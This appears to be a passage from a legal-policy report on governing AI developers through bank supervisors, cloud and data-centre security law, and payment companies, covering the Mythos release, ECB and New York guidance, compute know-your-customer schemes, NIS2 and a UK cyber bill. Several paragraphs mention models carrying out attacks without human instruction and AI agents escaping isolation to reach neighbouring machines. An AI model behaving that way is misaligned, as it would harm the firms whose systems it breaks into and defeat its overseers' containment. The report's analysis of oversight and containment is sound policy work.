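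Congress can also cancel guidance. In 2013 the agencies issued guidance on leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies that already carry heavy debt, and raised concerns about debts above six times a company's annual earnings. Many bankers treated six as a ceiling. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the guidance, though not binding, counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send such rules to Congress, which can cancel them by a simple majority in each house if the president signs or Congress overrides a veto. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation. Congress could cancel guidance on AI developers in the same way, which would leave the agency worse off than if it had never issued any. Congress never voted on the leveraged lending guidance, but the OCC and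 the FDIC withdrew it in December 2025.

The third limit is that judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. For forty years, under *Chevron*, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If an AI developer disputed that its product was a "similar function" under the Bank Service Company Act, the OCC would have to persuade the court that its reading was the best one. The OCC would have a respectable case for anything resembling data processing, because regulators have examined data processing companies for decades and judges may still give weight to long practice. It would have no such history to support a reading that covered how a laboratory trains its models.

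*Loper Bright* weakens an agency's position much less where Congress explicitly left a choice to the agency. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act, for example, requires banking agencies to set operational and managerial standards that they determine "to be appropriate". After public comment, the agencies could issue a binding rule on how banks use AI under this provision. It does not cover the AI developer, since the standards are for banks.

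### The 2024 proposals

These limits affect the plan that Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, and the Center for American Progress published in 2024. Phillips and Conner, who wrote its chapter on finance, proposed AI audits that would cover source code and training data and extend to companies that supply AI to banks. The plan also included applying to banks the minimum safety practices, such as impact assessments, that the White House budget office had set for federal agencies' own AI.

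Some existing law applied to AI without reinterpretation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Congress had required those reasons decades earlier, and a lender cannot avoid the duty by buying an opaque model. The law worked as Phillips and Conner hoped because it stated a concrete duty to the customer.

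The vendor audits are harder to defend. The Bank Service Company Act would support an audit of the fraud-screening service in the earlier example, and perhaps of the data used to adapt the model to that service. It is a much weaker basis for auditing all of a general model's training data just because one bank uses the model. The US Treasury's position in March 2024, which Phillips and Conner quote, also weighed against such audits. The Treasury explained that financial regulators generally avoid rules for specific technologies and expect banks to manage AI risks as they would those of any other technology. Under that approach, which British regulators share, a bank can manage only the risks it can identify from what its vendor discloses.

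In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that much of the plan drew on, and that April his budget office replaced the practices for federal agencies. A regulator could still adopt similar practices under banking law but could no longer present them as the government's standard.

### Mythos and the meeting at the Treasury

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and work out how to exploit them. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) reports that engineers with no security training ran the model overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. Anthropic had identified thousands of serious flaws, and software makers had repaired less than 1 per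 cent of them. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their systems first, and it promised a public report within 90 days.

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the two officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

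It is less clear what the government asked of Anthropic. Hassett said that the company had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". *Anthropic to brief leading finance ministries central banks on Claude Mythos* attributes the restriction to a White House request but gives no source. Anthropic presented the decision as its own, based on its testing. It had briefed officials before the announcement, so both accounts may be partly true. The bankers' meeting is very unlikely to have caused the restriction, because Anthropic announced it the same day.

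Other authorities followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers. By mid-April, supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) were preparing questions for the banks they oversee, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). In May, Andrew Bailey, who is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, asked Anthropic to brief the board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. KSL's *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* reported that the company would do so.

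American supervisors then paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC wanted to give banks time to fix the weaknesses the model had exposed. Dimon thought JPMorgan had hundreds of people working on this full time. Examiners stayed in touch with the banks, and the OCC was running its own trial of Mythos. The pause was probably sensible, since the people who prepare for an examination often also fix the software.

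### Europe sets a deadline

Euro-area banks faced the same flaws without access to the model that found them. The ECB's Frank Elderson told them their lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction", Insurance Journal (2026) reported. On 7 July the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the largest banks and gave them until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. The banks were to start by securing systems exposed to the internet and fixing known flaws faster, and later replace ageing technology. They also had to find out how much they relied on outside software and get assurances from their suppliers.

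Officials from the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve spoke on the same day and sounded much milder. In *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, Canepa quotes Bailey as saying that the task was "not about issuing edicts" and that regulators and banks should share what they knew of the weaknesses. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter oversight of lower-risk uses of AI. In a speech on 1 May, she had predicted that AI would become "a force multiplier for the financial system" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

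A bank would be unwise to treat the ECB's letter as mere advice, because the ECB can require information from the banks it supervises and issue binding decisions if a bank's plan is poor. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains that the ECB relied on DORA, which already requires banks to have a board-approved framework for managing technology risks.

It had no comparable way to get them access to Mythos. Talks between the EU and Anthropic had stalled by late May, according to a second-hand report in ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026), and euro-area banks were still without the model in July. In response, the European Commission promised a "blueprint" by the end of the year on how AI companies can grant access to European organisations. The blueprint is guidance that companies may ignore.

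### New York's September notice

New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses many banks, insurers and money transmitters, tied its guidance to Part 500, a binding regulation that requires financial firms to base their cybersecurity on a written risk assessment. On 21 May, the department sent firms two letters about frontier AI and heightened cyber threats. Neither created new duties, but National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warned that the department's guidance tends to become the benchmark in later examinations and enforcement.

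The notice of 10 September concerned the risk assessment itself. Its most relevant point for AI, highlighted in Hill's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* (2026), is that the launch of a powerful model may be a reason to update the assessment. Part 500 requires an update at least once a year and whenever a change in "the business or technology" materially alters the firm's cyber risk. Suppose an insurer runs its claims on fifteen-year-old software, and an AI company releases a model that can find flaws in such software. Before September, the insurer might have argued that another company's product launch was not a change in its own business or technology. The department now lists "exposure to frontier AI model developments" among the possible triggers for an update (Mondaq, *NYDFS Issues Extensive Guidance On Cybersecurity Risk Assessments*, 2026).

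The insurer could still make its argument in court, because guidance cannot amend a regulation, but it would probably prefer to update the assessment. At its next examination it will have to show how the assessment shaped its controls, as Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* (2026) explains. An old assessment that doesn't mention the new model would be hard to defend. In January 2025 the department fined PayPal $2 million for cybersecurity failures that breached Part 500.

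*New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reports that the department also uses the notice to ask firms to check whether several critical functions depend on one provider, which it did not do in its earlier guidance on vendors. *Important guidance on third party service provider cyber risk* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) reports that the earlier guidance, from October 2025, expressly covered suppliers of AI and cloud services. Such dependence is easier to find than to reduce. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey in which only 58 per cent of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. A regulator can tell the other 42 per cent to ask for better contracts, but small banks have little bargaining power.

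### Which requests had legal force

The Treasury meeting involved the most senior officials but was the least formal legally. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) notes that the meeting produced no rule, written record or public statement. Its author, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that the warning may bind the banks anyway. If a bank is attacked, shareholders could accuse its directors of ignoring a red flag, or investors could complain that it failed to disclose a known risk. Shah also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might call the bank's security unreasonable. This is his weakest point because the commission's statute exempts banks, though not every company in a banking group. No court has ruled on a warning of this kind. Shah recommends that officials write down what they told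 the banks and send it to them in confidence, a modest remedy that seems right.

New York's notice and the ECB's letter both drew on binding duties, and the ECB's letter also set a deadline. Bailey's meetings created no new duty. Banks are legally required to answer American examiners' questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October 2026 three federal regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, used AI agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank that gave a poor answer to the last question could expect to be told to improve.

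None of the requests to Anthropic had legal force under financial law. The company could have declined to brief the Financial Stability Board and could have released Mythos in April without breaking any banking rule. It had reasons to cooperate, including its reputation and a separate court dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Another developer might not have cooperated.

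### Safer banks and safer developers

The authorities were trying to protect banks from Mythos, and their powers were well suited to that task. Cybersecurity is within their mandate. The standard is imperfect but usable, since examiners can check how quickly a bank repairs a known flaw or whether it has an inventory of its software. They also have the bank's records and years of familiarity with its systems. Sanctions range from a written instruction to a fine, and regulators already make banks hold some capital against operational risks such as cyberattacks. Politicians were supportive too, at least while the request was for better defences.

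Repairing flaws should also protect banks from attackers who use other models, because a repaired flaw can't be exploited with any model. Anand and colleagues reported that in October the security company CrowdStrike attributed a hack on South Korean banks to a person in China who had probably used a Chinese-developed agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code.

All six answers are worse when the goal is to make the developer safer. Banking statutes give regulators authority over banks and the services they buy, so an examiner can reach a developer only as far as one of those services extends. With Mythos, that may not be far. Banks used it to test their own code, which is hard to describe as bookkeeping, and even a generous court would let the examiner look only at how that testing service worked. The examiner would have no standard for judging the model itself, since the agencies left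 generative AI out of their guidance. The OCC's trial was a good way to build skill, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to provide the model. The Capital One case suggests that when something goes wrong on a vendor's machines, the bank is easier to fine than the vendor. And because Bowman prefers lighter oversight, the Federal Reserve is unlikely to test the limits of a 1962 statute on an AI laboratory.

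Anthropic reduced the danger from Mythos at its source by restricting the release while it still controlled who could use the model. If it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), anyone could have copied them, and regulators could have told banks to hurry but could have done nothing about the model. New York's department is in a different position from the federal agencies here. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), it has rulemaking and enforcement powers over large frontier developers even where Part 500 does not cover them. Those powers come from the state's new AI statute, the RAISE Act, not from banking law.

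## Security rules for cloud and data-centre providers

A bank examiner can ask about an AI model only to the extent that a bank uses it. Cloud and data-centre providers, however, supply the chips, power and network that developers use to train models, whether or not a bank is involved. Governments have tried to use this position by requiring providers to check their customers and report large training runs, or by regulating the security of their facilities as they regulate that of power stations.

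### What a compute provider can do and see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the first idea. It defines a compute provider as any firm that supplies computing power for AI, even if only to its own researchers. Airlines already check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and the paper proposes that compute providers act as a similar intermediary between regulators and developers, in four roles.

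As a securer, the provider protects models from theft and sabotage. It guards the building, updates the chips' built-in software, runs firewalls and keeps customers' workloads apart. The customer has to control its own passwords and staff. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough against opportunistic attackers if the provider and customer both do their part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

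As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who used its machines and how much, most of which it already needs for billing. If a model later causes harm, investigators could use these records to trace it to the company that rented the chips. The provider would usually keep the records to itself until an authority with legal power requested them.

A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers claim. It could confirm a customer's identity, work out whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, and estimate how much computing power the job used. Heim and colleagues judge all three checks feasible or likely to be feasible for very large jobs. The provider could not confirm that a customer had run a particular safety test, because it cannot normally see the customer's code.

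A provider acting as an enforcer cuts off customers who break the rules. Providers already suspend accounts, for instance when customers don't pay. They cannot yet block a specific model without disrupting the customer's other work, because they don't know which model is running.

The roles therefore depend on five kinds of information, which Heim and colleagues describe from interviews and providers' privacy policies.

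| Information | Examples | What it can reveal | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Who is renting the machines | Yes, with false details |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computing power the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, but the job would probably run slower |
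| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Partly, with the same drawback |
| Code and data | The model, its training data, its tests | What the developer is building | The provider normally cannot see it |

Billing records are more useful than they sound. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. The provider wants to know when the developer might pass 10²⁶ operations, the line that New York and California use for frontier developers:

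10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

With the chips at full speed, the developer would need 58 days to finish a run of that size. Chips never run at full speed for weeks, and at 40 per cent of it the developer would need about 145 days. So the provider can rule out such a run before day 58 without looking at anything private, and after that it has a reason to ask questions.

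Identifying the type of job is less certain. Heim and colleagues cite software that told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy on data from a research cluster, but they warn that real customers' jobs vary more and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. For example, if a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of them frontier training runs, a detector that classified each kind correctly 95 per cent of the time would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 other jobs. About five out of six reports to the regulator would then be false alarms. Heim and colleagues would therefore combine the software with customers' own declarations and follow up doubtful cases.

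### Know-your-customer checks above a threshold

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had already worked out the identity checks in more detail, using banking as its model. A provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It would also ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. The provider would report to the authorities any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, such as one with unclear funding or an owner on a sanctions list.

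These checks would apply only to customers using more than a threshold amount of computing power. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which they valued at about $50 million, so that the checks would apply to a handful of companies. They expected the threshold to change, since it might have to fall as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, or rise as society got better at coping with such models.

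A provider cannot know exactly how much a customer will use, so Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. In the example above, these would come on days 29 and 46 if the provider assumed full speed. They think few customers would be close to the threshold, because most need far less and the largest developers need far more. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team, which already wants to know who is paying.

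American regulators scarcely enforced the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim conclude from this that a regulator should be willing to fine cloud companies early for deliberate breaches. They also want rewards for whistleblowers and a new unit in the US Commerce Department, since an ordinary regulator would know much less about computing than the companies it supervised.

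Identity checks reveal little about whether a model is safe, but Egan and Heim see them as a foundation for enforcing safety norms. A provider could ask customers for proof of safe-development practices before giving them access to its computers, but Congress would first have to make those practices compulsory.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, in this case malicious hacking from abroad. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 told the department to make the same companies also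 report foreign customers who trained very capable models.

Commerce published one proposed rule for both on 29 January 2024. A cloud company would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity. It would also have had to ensure that its foreign resellers did the same, and certify its identity-check programme to Commerce every year. Companies with a good programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

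A cloud company would have had 15 days to tell Commerce if it knew of a transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential for use in cyberattacks. Biden's order provisionally defined such a model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on a cluster in a single data centre with a maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The developer in the earlier example had a fifth of that capacity, so it could have passed 10²⁶ operations by training for longer and still have fallen outside the definition.

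Cloud and hosting companies objected to the cost and expected foreign customers to move to providers that required less information. They also objected to reporting on work that they promise customers not to inspect. The concerns about cost and lost customers were strongest for the identity checks, which applied to every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server. Egan and Heim had suggested light checks for ordinary customers and thorough ones only above the threshold. Heim and colleagues favoured customer checks but warned that some measures then under discussion might be too broad and breach confidentiality.

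The proposal covered only foreign customers, so an American start-up could have trained a dangerous model on an American cloud without appearing in any report. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers above the frontier threshold, then verification, then the authority to withhold computing power. The emergency law would have been a poor basis for this expansion because it concerns foreign interests. Egan and Heim also expected that covering a developer's own machines would require another presidential order.

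Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and the department does not appear to have issued one since. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports, but the identity checks kept their legal basis because Trump's own 2021 order remained in force.

American officials have since relied more on export controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to serve a customer based in China if they knew it was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to chips used remotely. Egan and Heim had recommended a narrow version of this approach in 2023, aimed at companies on the government's restricted list, and argued against a blanket ban because Chinese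 developers would find other suppliers. Unlike the exporter of a chip, a cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any time. But export controls serve national security, so they don't restrain a careless laboratory in California.

### The EU's NIS2 directive

The EU's 2022 directive on network and information security, known as NIS2, covers cloud companies and data-centre operators alongside energy, transport and hospitals. It generally applies to firms with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets. Large cloud and data-centre firms count as "essential" entities, and medium-sized ones as "important". Each normally answers to a national authority in the country of its main establishment. Firms from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

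Article 21 requires these firms to manage risks to their systems. They need plans for handling incidents and restoring service, controls on who has access, and checks on their suppliers. Directors must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. After a significant incident, a firm has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and a month for a final report. Authorities may inspect essential entities at any time, but normally investigate important entities only after signs that they have broken the rules.

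National laws must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for important ones at no less than €7 million or 1.4 per cent. The cloud company with €73 billion in turnover could owe €1.46 billion here, compared with at most €364 million under the EU's financial rules. Regulators can also fine companies under NIS2 for poor security itself, not only for refusing to cooperate.

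The directive leaves an important gap for AI. Its preamble says that the term "data centre service" should not apply to an in-house data centre that a company runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own data centre and sells no covered services could therefore remain outside the directive, regardless of the data centre's size.

Some European legislators now want to add to the duties in Article 21. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* describes a draft of 12 November 2026 by the two MEPs leading work on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Under the draft, companies in NIS2's most critical sectors would have to assess whether any of their cloud workloads are important enough to essential services or public security to need a higher level of assurance. The draft shows that legislators can add a requirement to an existing security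 duty. But it is about keeping services running and depending less on a few suppliers, and it does not cover what a model can do.

### Britain's cyber-security bill

British ministers designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to Prospect's *Right infrastructure, right place*. This put them in the same class as water and energy, but cyber-security regulation still did not cover them. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would change that by amending regulations from 2018. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that ministers wanted to match the scope of NIS2.

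The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing load, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Ofcom would regulate them, and the duties would also apply to foreign operators that provide the service in the UK, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The 2018 regulations already cover cloud companies, with the ICO as their regulator. Microsoft complained that a cloud company with its own data centres might face two sets of duties for the same building.

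The British rules cover in-house data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which NIS2 leaves out. Clusters for frontier training draw far more than 10 megawatts, so a developer that built one in Britain for its own use would have to register with Ofcom and secure it.

Operators would have to take proportionate security measures and, after a serious incident, send a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. As introduced, the bill set maximum fines of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, whichever is higher, and £10 million or 2 per cent for lesser ones. Singapore has gone further by licensing major data centres. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that a law passed in October will require licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10 per cent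 of Singapore turnover.

According to the UK Parliament, ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill on 12 November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee examined it in early September. At the end of November, Downing Street was still promising to pass it.

### Whether a secure building includes a safe model

Suppose the bill has become law and a developer is training a frontier model in a 40-megawatt data centre near London. An Ofcom inspector asks the data centre's operator whether thieves could copy the model, whether an AI agent under training could break into neighbouring machines, and whether the developer has tested if the model would help someone make nerve gas.

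The first question is plainly about security, because a copied model is stolen data and the operator controls the doors, the network and the separation between customers. The second is almost as clearly about security, because an attack on a neighbouring system is a cyber incident whether a person or a program carries it out. Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which their models showed that they could carry out attacks without human instruction. Ofcom could ask for the same kind of isolation that a financial regulator might seek for banks' systems, and treat any escape as a reportable incident.

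The third question falls outside the duty because what a model knows about nerve gas doesn't affect the security of the building. The operator could not answer it anyway, since it normally can't see the developer's tests. A minister's explanation of the bill also points to a narrow reading. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, he said the government had kept the scope tight and focused on essential services whose failure would threaten lives. A court would look for much clearer wording before letting Ofcom regulate the contents of a model.

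Several members of Parliament have tried to add those words. Baroness Kidron's amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would have added AI products to the definition of a digital service. Its purpose was to find out whether the bill already covered chatbots. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that they use or deploy, in an AI emergency (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a "kill switch" in the Lords. Mondaq reports that the government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

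Ministers had a point about shutting down data centres, which may also hold hospital records. Shutting down a single AI system would do much less damage, but Heim and colleagues found that providers cannot yet identify a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. In practice, the provider would have to cut off the developer's whole account. The provider could do this, and the developer may well deserve it in an emergency, but ministers would need to know which account to name.

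The bill offers another way to regulate developers. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, regulators could designate a company as a "critical supplier" if it supplies businesses they regulate and disruption to its service would significantly affect the economy or daily life. If an energy company ran its control room with an AI model, the model's developer might be designated. As with critical third parties in finance, designation depends on how much others rely on the supplier, not on how dangerous its model is.

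The government's own AI amendment, tabled on 19 October 2026, could matter more than any of these. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith reads it much more broadly. She thinks officials could also require developers to test their models, and ministers could impose sanctions on those that refused. If she is right, the nerve gas question might have an answer where the danger also concerned cyber-security or an essential service. But the power would come from a new clause about AI, because the ordinary duty to secure a building does not extend that far.

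### Ways around the provider, and the replies

A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to check it. This is a growing problem, because several leading developers are among the companies with the most computing power. Heim and colleagues argue that the law should treat internal use like any other, and that a company should not avoid the rules by declining to call itself a customer. This would bring in-house computing under the rules, but Google's cloud staff would be reporting on Google's researchers. Banks do not have the same conflict of interest, because they have no particular reason to protect a stranger who opens an account. For in-house computing, a regulator would need its own inspectors or an outside auditor who could read the power meters and chip records.

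Developers could also split their work across several clouds to stay under the threshold at each, much as people make smaller cash deposits to avoid reports on those above $10,000. Egan and Heim argue that this would be slow and expensive, because training works best on chips that sit close together with very fast connections. They also suggest that providers could compare customer lists using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists have in common. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim want official guidance or a statutory exemption.

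The technical barriers to splitting a training run across sites are getting weaker. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, though it owned those sites and the network between them, which is very different from renting five clusters under false names. Still, developers could avoid a threshold that counts only machines in one building, like the one in Biden's order, by using two buildings. A rule that added up a customer's use across sites and providers would be harder to avoid, if providers actually shared their records.

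Cloud companies' most likely objection is customer privacy. Some now sell "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to prevent even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Proponents of the rules answer that their main checks use only billing and technical records, and that the customers affected are a few large companies, which have less protection than individuals under privacy law. This is convincing for records of how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but less so for detailed machine data, which Heim and colleagues admit could expose something about a customer's work. With further research, confidential-computing hardware might also help regulators by letting a developer prove one fact about a training run, such as the kind of data used, without revealing the rest.

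Finally, customers can switch to foreign providers. Egan and Heim expected even a purely American scheme to matter worldwide because American companies dominate cloud computing, and they counted on the threat of withholding chips to bring in other countries. But they acknowledged that acting alone could drive privacy-minded customers to foreign clouds, so they wanted an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force. Europe's attempt to rely less on American providers adds to the problem, because Washington cannot check customers through Amazon or Microsoft once they move to European clouds. It would need European governments to adopt the same rule.

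### Where the two approaches hold up

Customer checks and infrastructure law have different weaknesses. Legislators wrote NIS2 and the British bill for cyber-security, so both provide solid authority to act on theft and escaping agents, but little beyond that. The Commerce proposal had a clear legal basis for checking foreign customers but none for checking American ones. Both approaches are attractive because of their reach, since few developers can train a frontier model without a very large data centre, but NIS2 loses most of that reach when the developer owns the data centre.

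The standard for customer checks is unusually precise, because it is clear whether a provider has verified a customer's owners, and computing use can be calculated by multiplying chips by hours. "Proportionate" security is vaguer, although examiners have long experience of applying it to ordinary systems. Regulators would still need to define adequate protection for a frontier model against a foreign intelligence service, which Heim and colleagues think the usual measures would not stop.

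Providers have plenty of information and the skill to interpret it. Regulators are less well prepared. Ofcom would be new to inspecting data centres, and Egan and Heim expected Commerce to need outside experts so that it did not come to rely on the cloud companies' views. Fines of 2 or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover would hurt any company, but losing access to computing power would hurt a developer more. No law described here allows a regulator to cut off that access merely because a developer has no safety framework.

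Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes the Data Centre Covenant that British ministers published on 28 October 2026. Under it, "strategic" data centres that meet five tests may get help in reaching the front of the queue for grid power. One test is security, which includes meeting cyber standards above the legal minimum and sharing information with the government. This offer may work better than a penalty, because power has become the main limit on building and operators badly want it. Microsoft recently withdrew from a planned £2 billion site in Essex after a warning that it might wait until the early or mid-2030s for enough electricity. Ministers have not yet settled what counts as strategic. They could ask operators to rent large clusters only to developers with published safety frameworks, but this condition would bind only operators that wanted the help, and ministers would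 have to show that it was a proper use of their powers over the grid.

Political support is weakest for measures that might slow down AI. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. She blames regulatory friction and fears that the October clause will add to it. British companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so a delay could leave them less secure. That is a good reason for a regulator to test models quickly, but a much weaker one for leaving data centres without basic security. Ministers have met little resistance to the data-centre part of the bill.

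## Payment companies as enforcers, and the legal limits

Payment companies can cut off part of an AI developer's income, and they have done this to AI sites, mostly over sexual images. They act under private contracts and need no new law, so a regulator might hope to use them to enforce AI safety norms. American law limits how much officials may pressure them, and since 2025 federal policy has turned against such pressure.

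### Who can stop a card payment

Suppose someone pays by card for credits on a website that generates images. The website sends the card details to a processor, which handles the technical side of payments for merchants. The processor passes them to the website's bank, called the acquirer, which accepts card payments on the website's behalf. The request then goes through a network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. The money follows later, minus a fee for each company. Some companies fill more than one role. American Express, for instance, is often both the network and the card issuer.

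A cardholder's bank can refuse a payment to a website, but this affects only that bank's cardholders. The website's processor or acquirer can close its account and stop every card payment the website takes through that company. Their right to do so comes from the merchant agreement, the contract the website signed to accept cards.

The network usually has no contract with the website, but it has contracts with the banks and requires acquirers to police their merchants. Mastercard's rules, for example, forbid transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard, in its sole discretion, thinks may damage its goodwill or brand. A network can fine an acquirer whose merchant breaks the rules, so acquirers write the rules into their merchant agreements. An acquirer that closes an account for a serious breach must also enter the merchant in a database that Mastercard runs. Other acquirers check the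 database before they accept a new merchant, and an entry normally stays there for five years.

Under the brand rule, nobody has to prove that a merchant broke the law, and acquirers have little reason to wait for proof. An acquirer that keeps 0.3 per cent of a website's $500,000 in monthly sales earns $1,500 a month, and one fine from the network could cost it years of that income. Banks drop whole classes of customer under money-laundering rules for much the same reason.

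### What Civitai and Tensor.Art changed

Civitai, a website backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lets people share AI models and generate images and videos, which they pay for with an on-site currency called Buzz. Its users had made sexual images of people without their consent, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

In early May 2025, Civitai banned some types of adult content and restricted images of real people because its payment provider had asked for changes. The provider dropped it anyway, and Civitai told users that card payments for Buzz and new memberships would stop on 23 May. It then banned all content depicting real people and began removing existing uploads of it. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, a news article from that month, quotes the company as saying the ban was "a requirement to continue conversations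 with specialist payment partners".

Civitai made its biggest change after losing its payment provider, because it needed a new one. Payment companies therefore influenced the product at least twice in a month, without a regulator's order or a court case. Their influence was limited, though, because Civitai turned to cryptocurrency, as Missoula Current reported, and anyone who had already downloaded a model of a real person could keep using it at home.

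Tensor.Art, a similar site, followed in July. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site "temporarily" restricted models, tools and posts that involved pornography or real celebrities, and blamed pressure from payment processors. The restriction covered far more than images made without consent, including pornographic drawings of imaginary people. Such drawings don't harm anyone in the way that a fake video of a real woman does, but a site that needs its card account back has little reason to argue for treating them differently.

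### The attorneys general's letter

State officials then asked the payment industry to do more of this. On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general from 44 states and three territories signed a letter to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay about sexual deepfakes, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). They sent a second letter to search engines.

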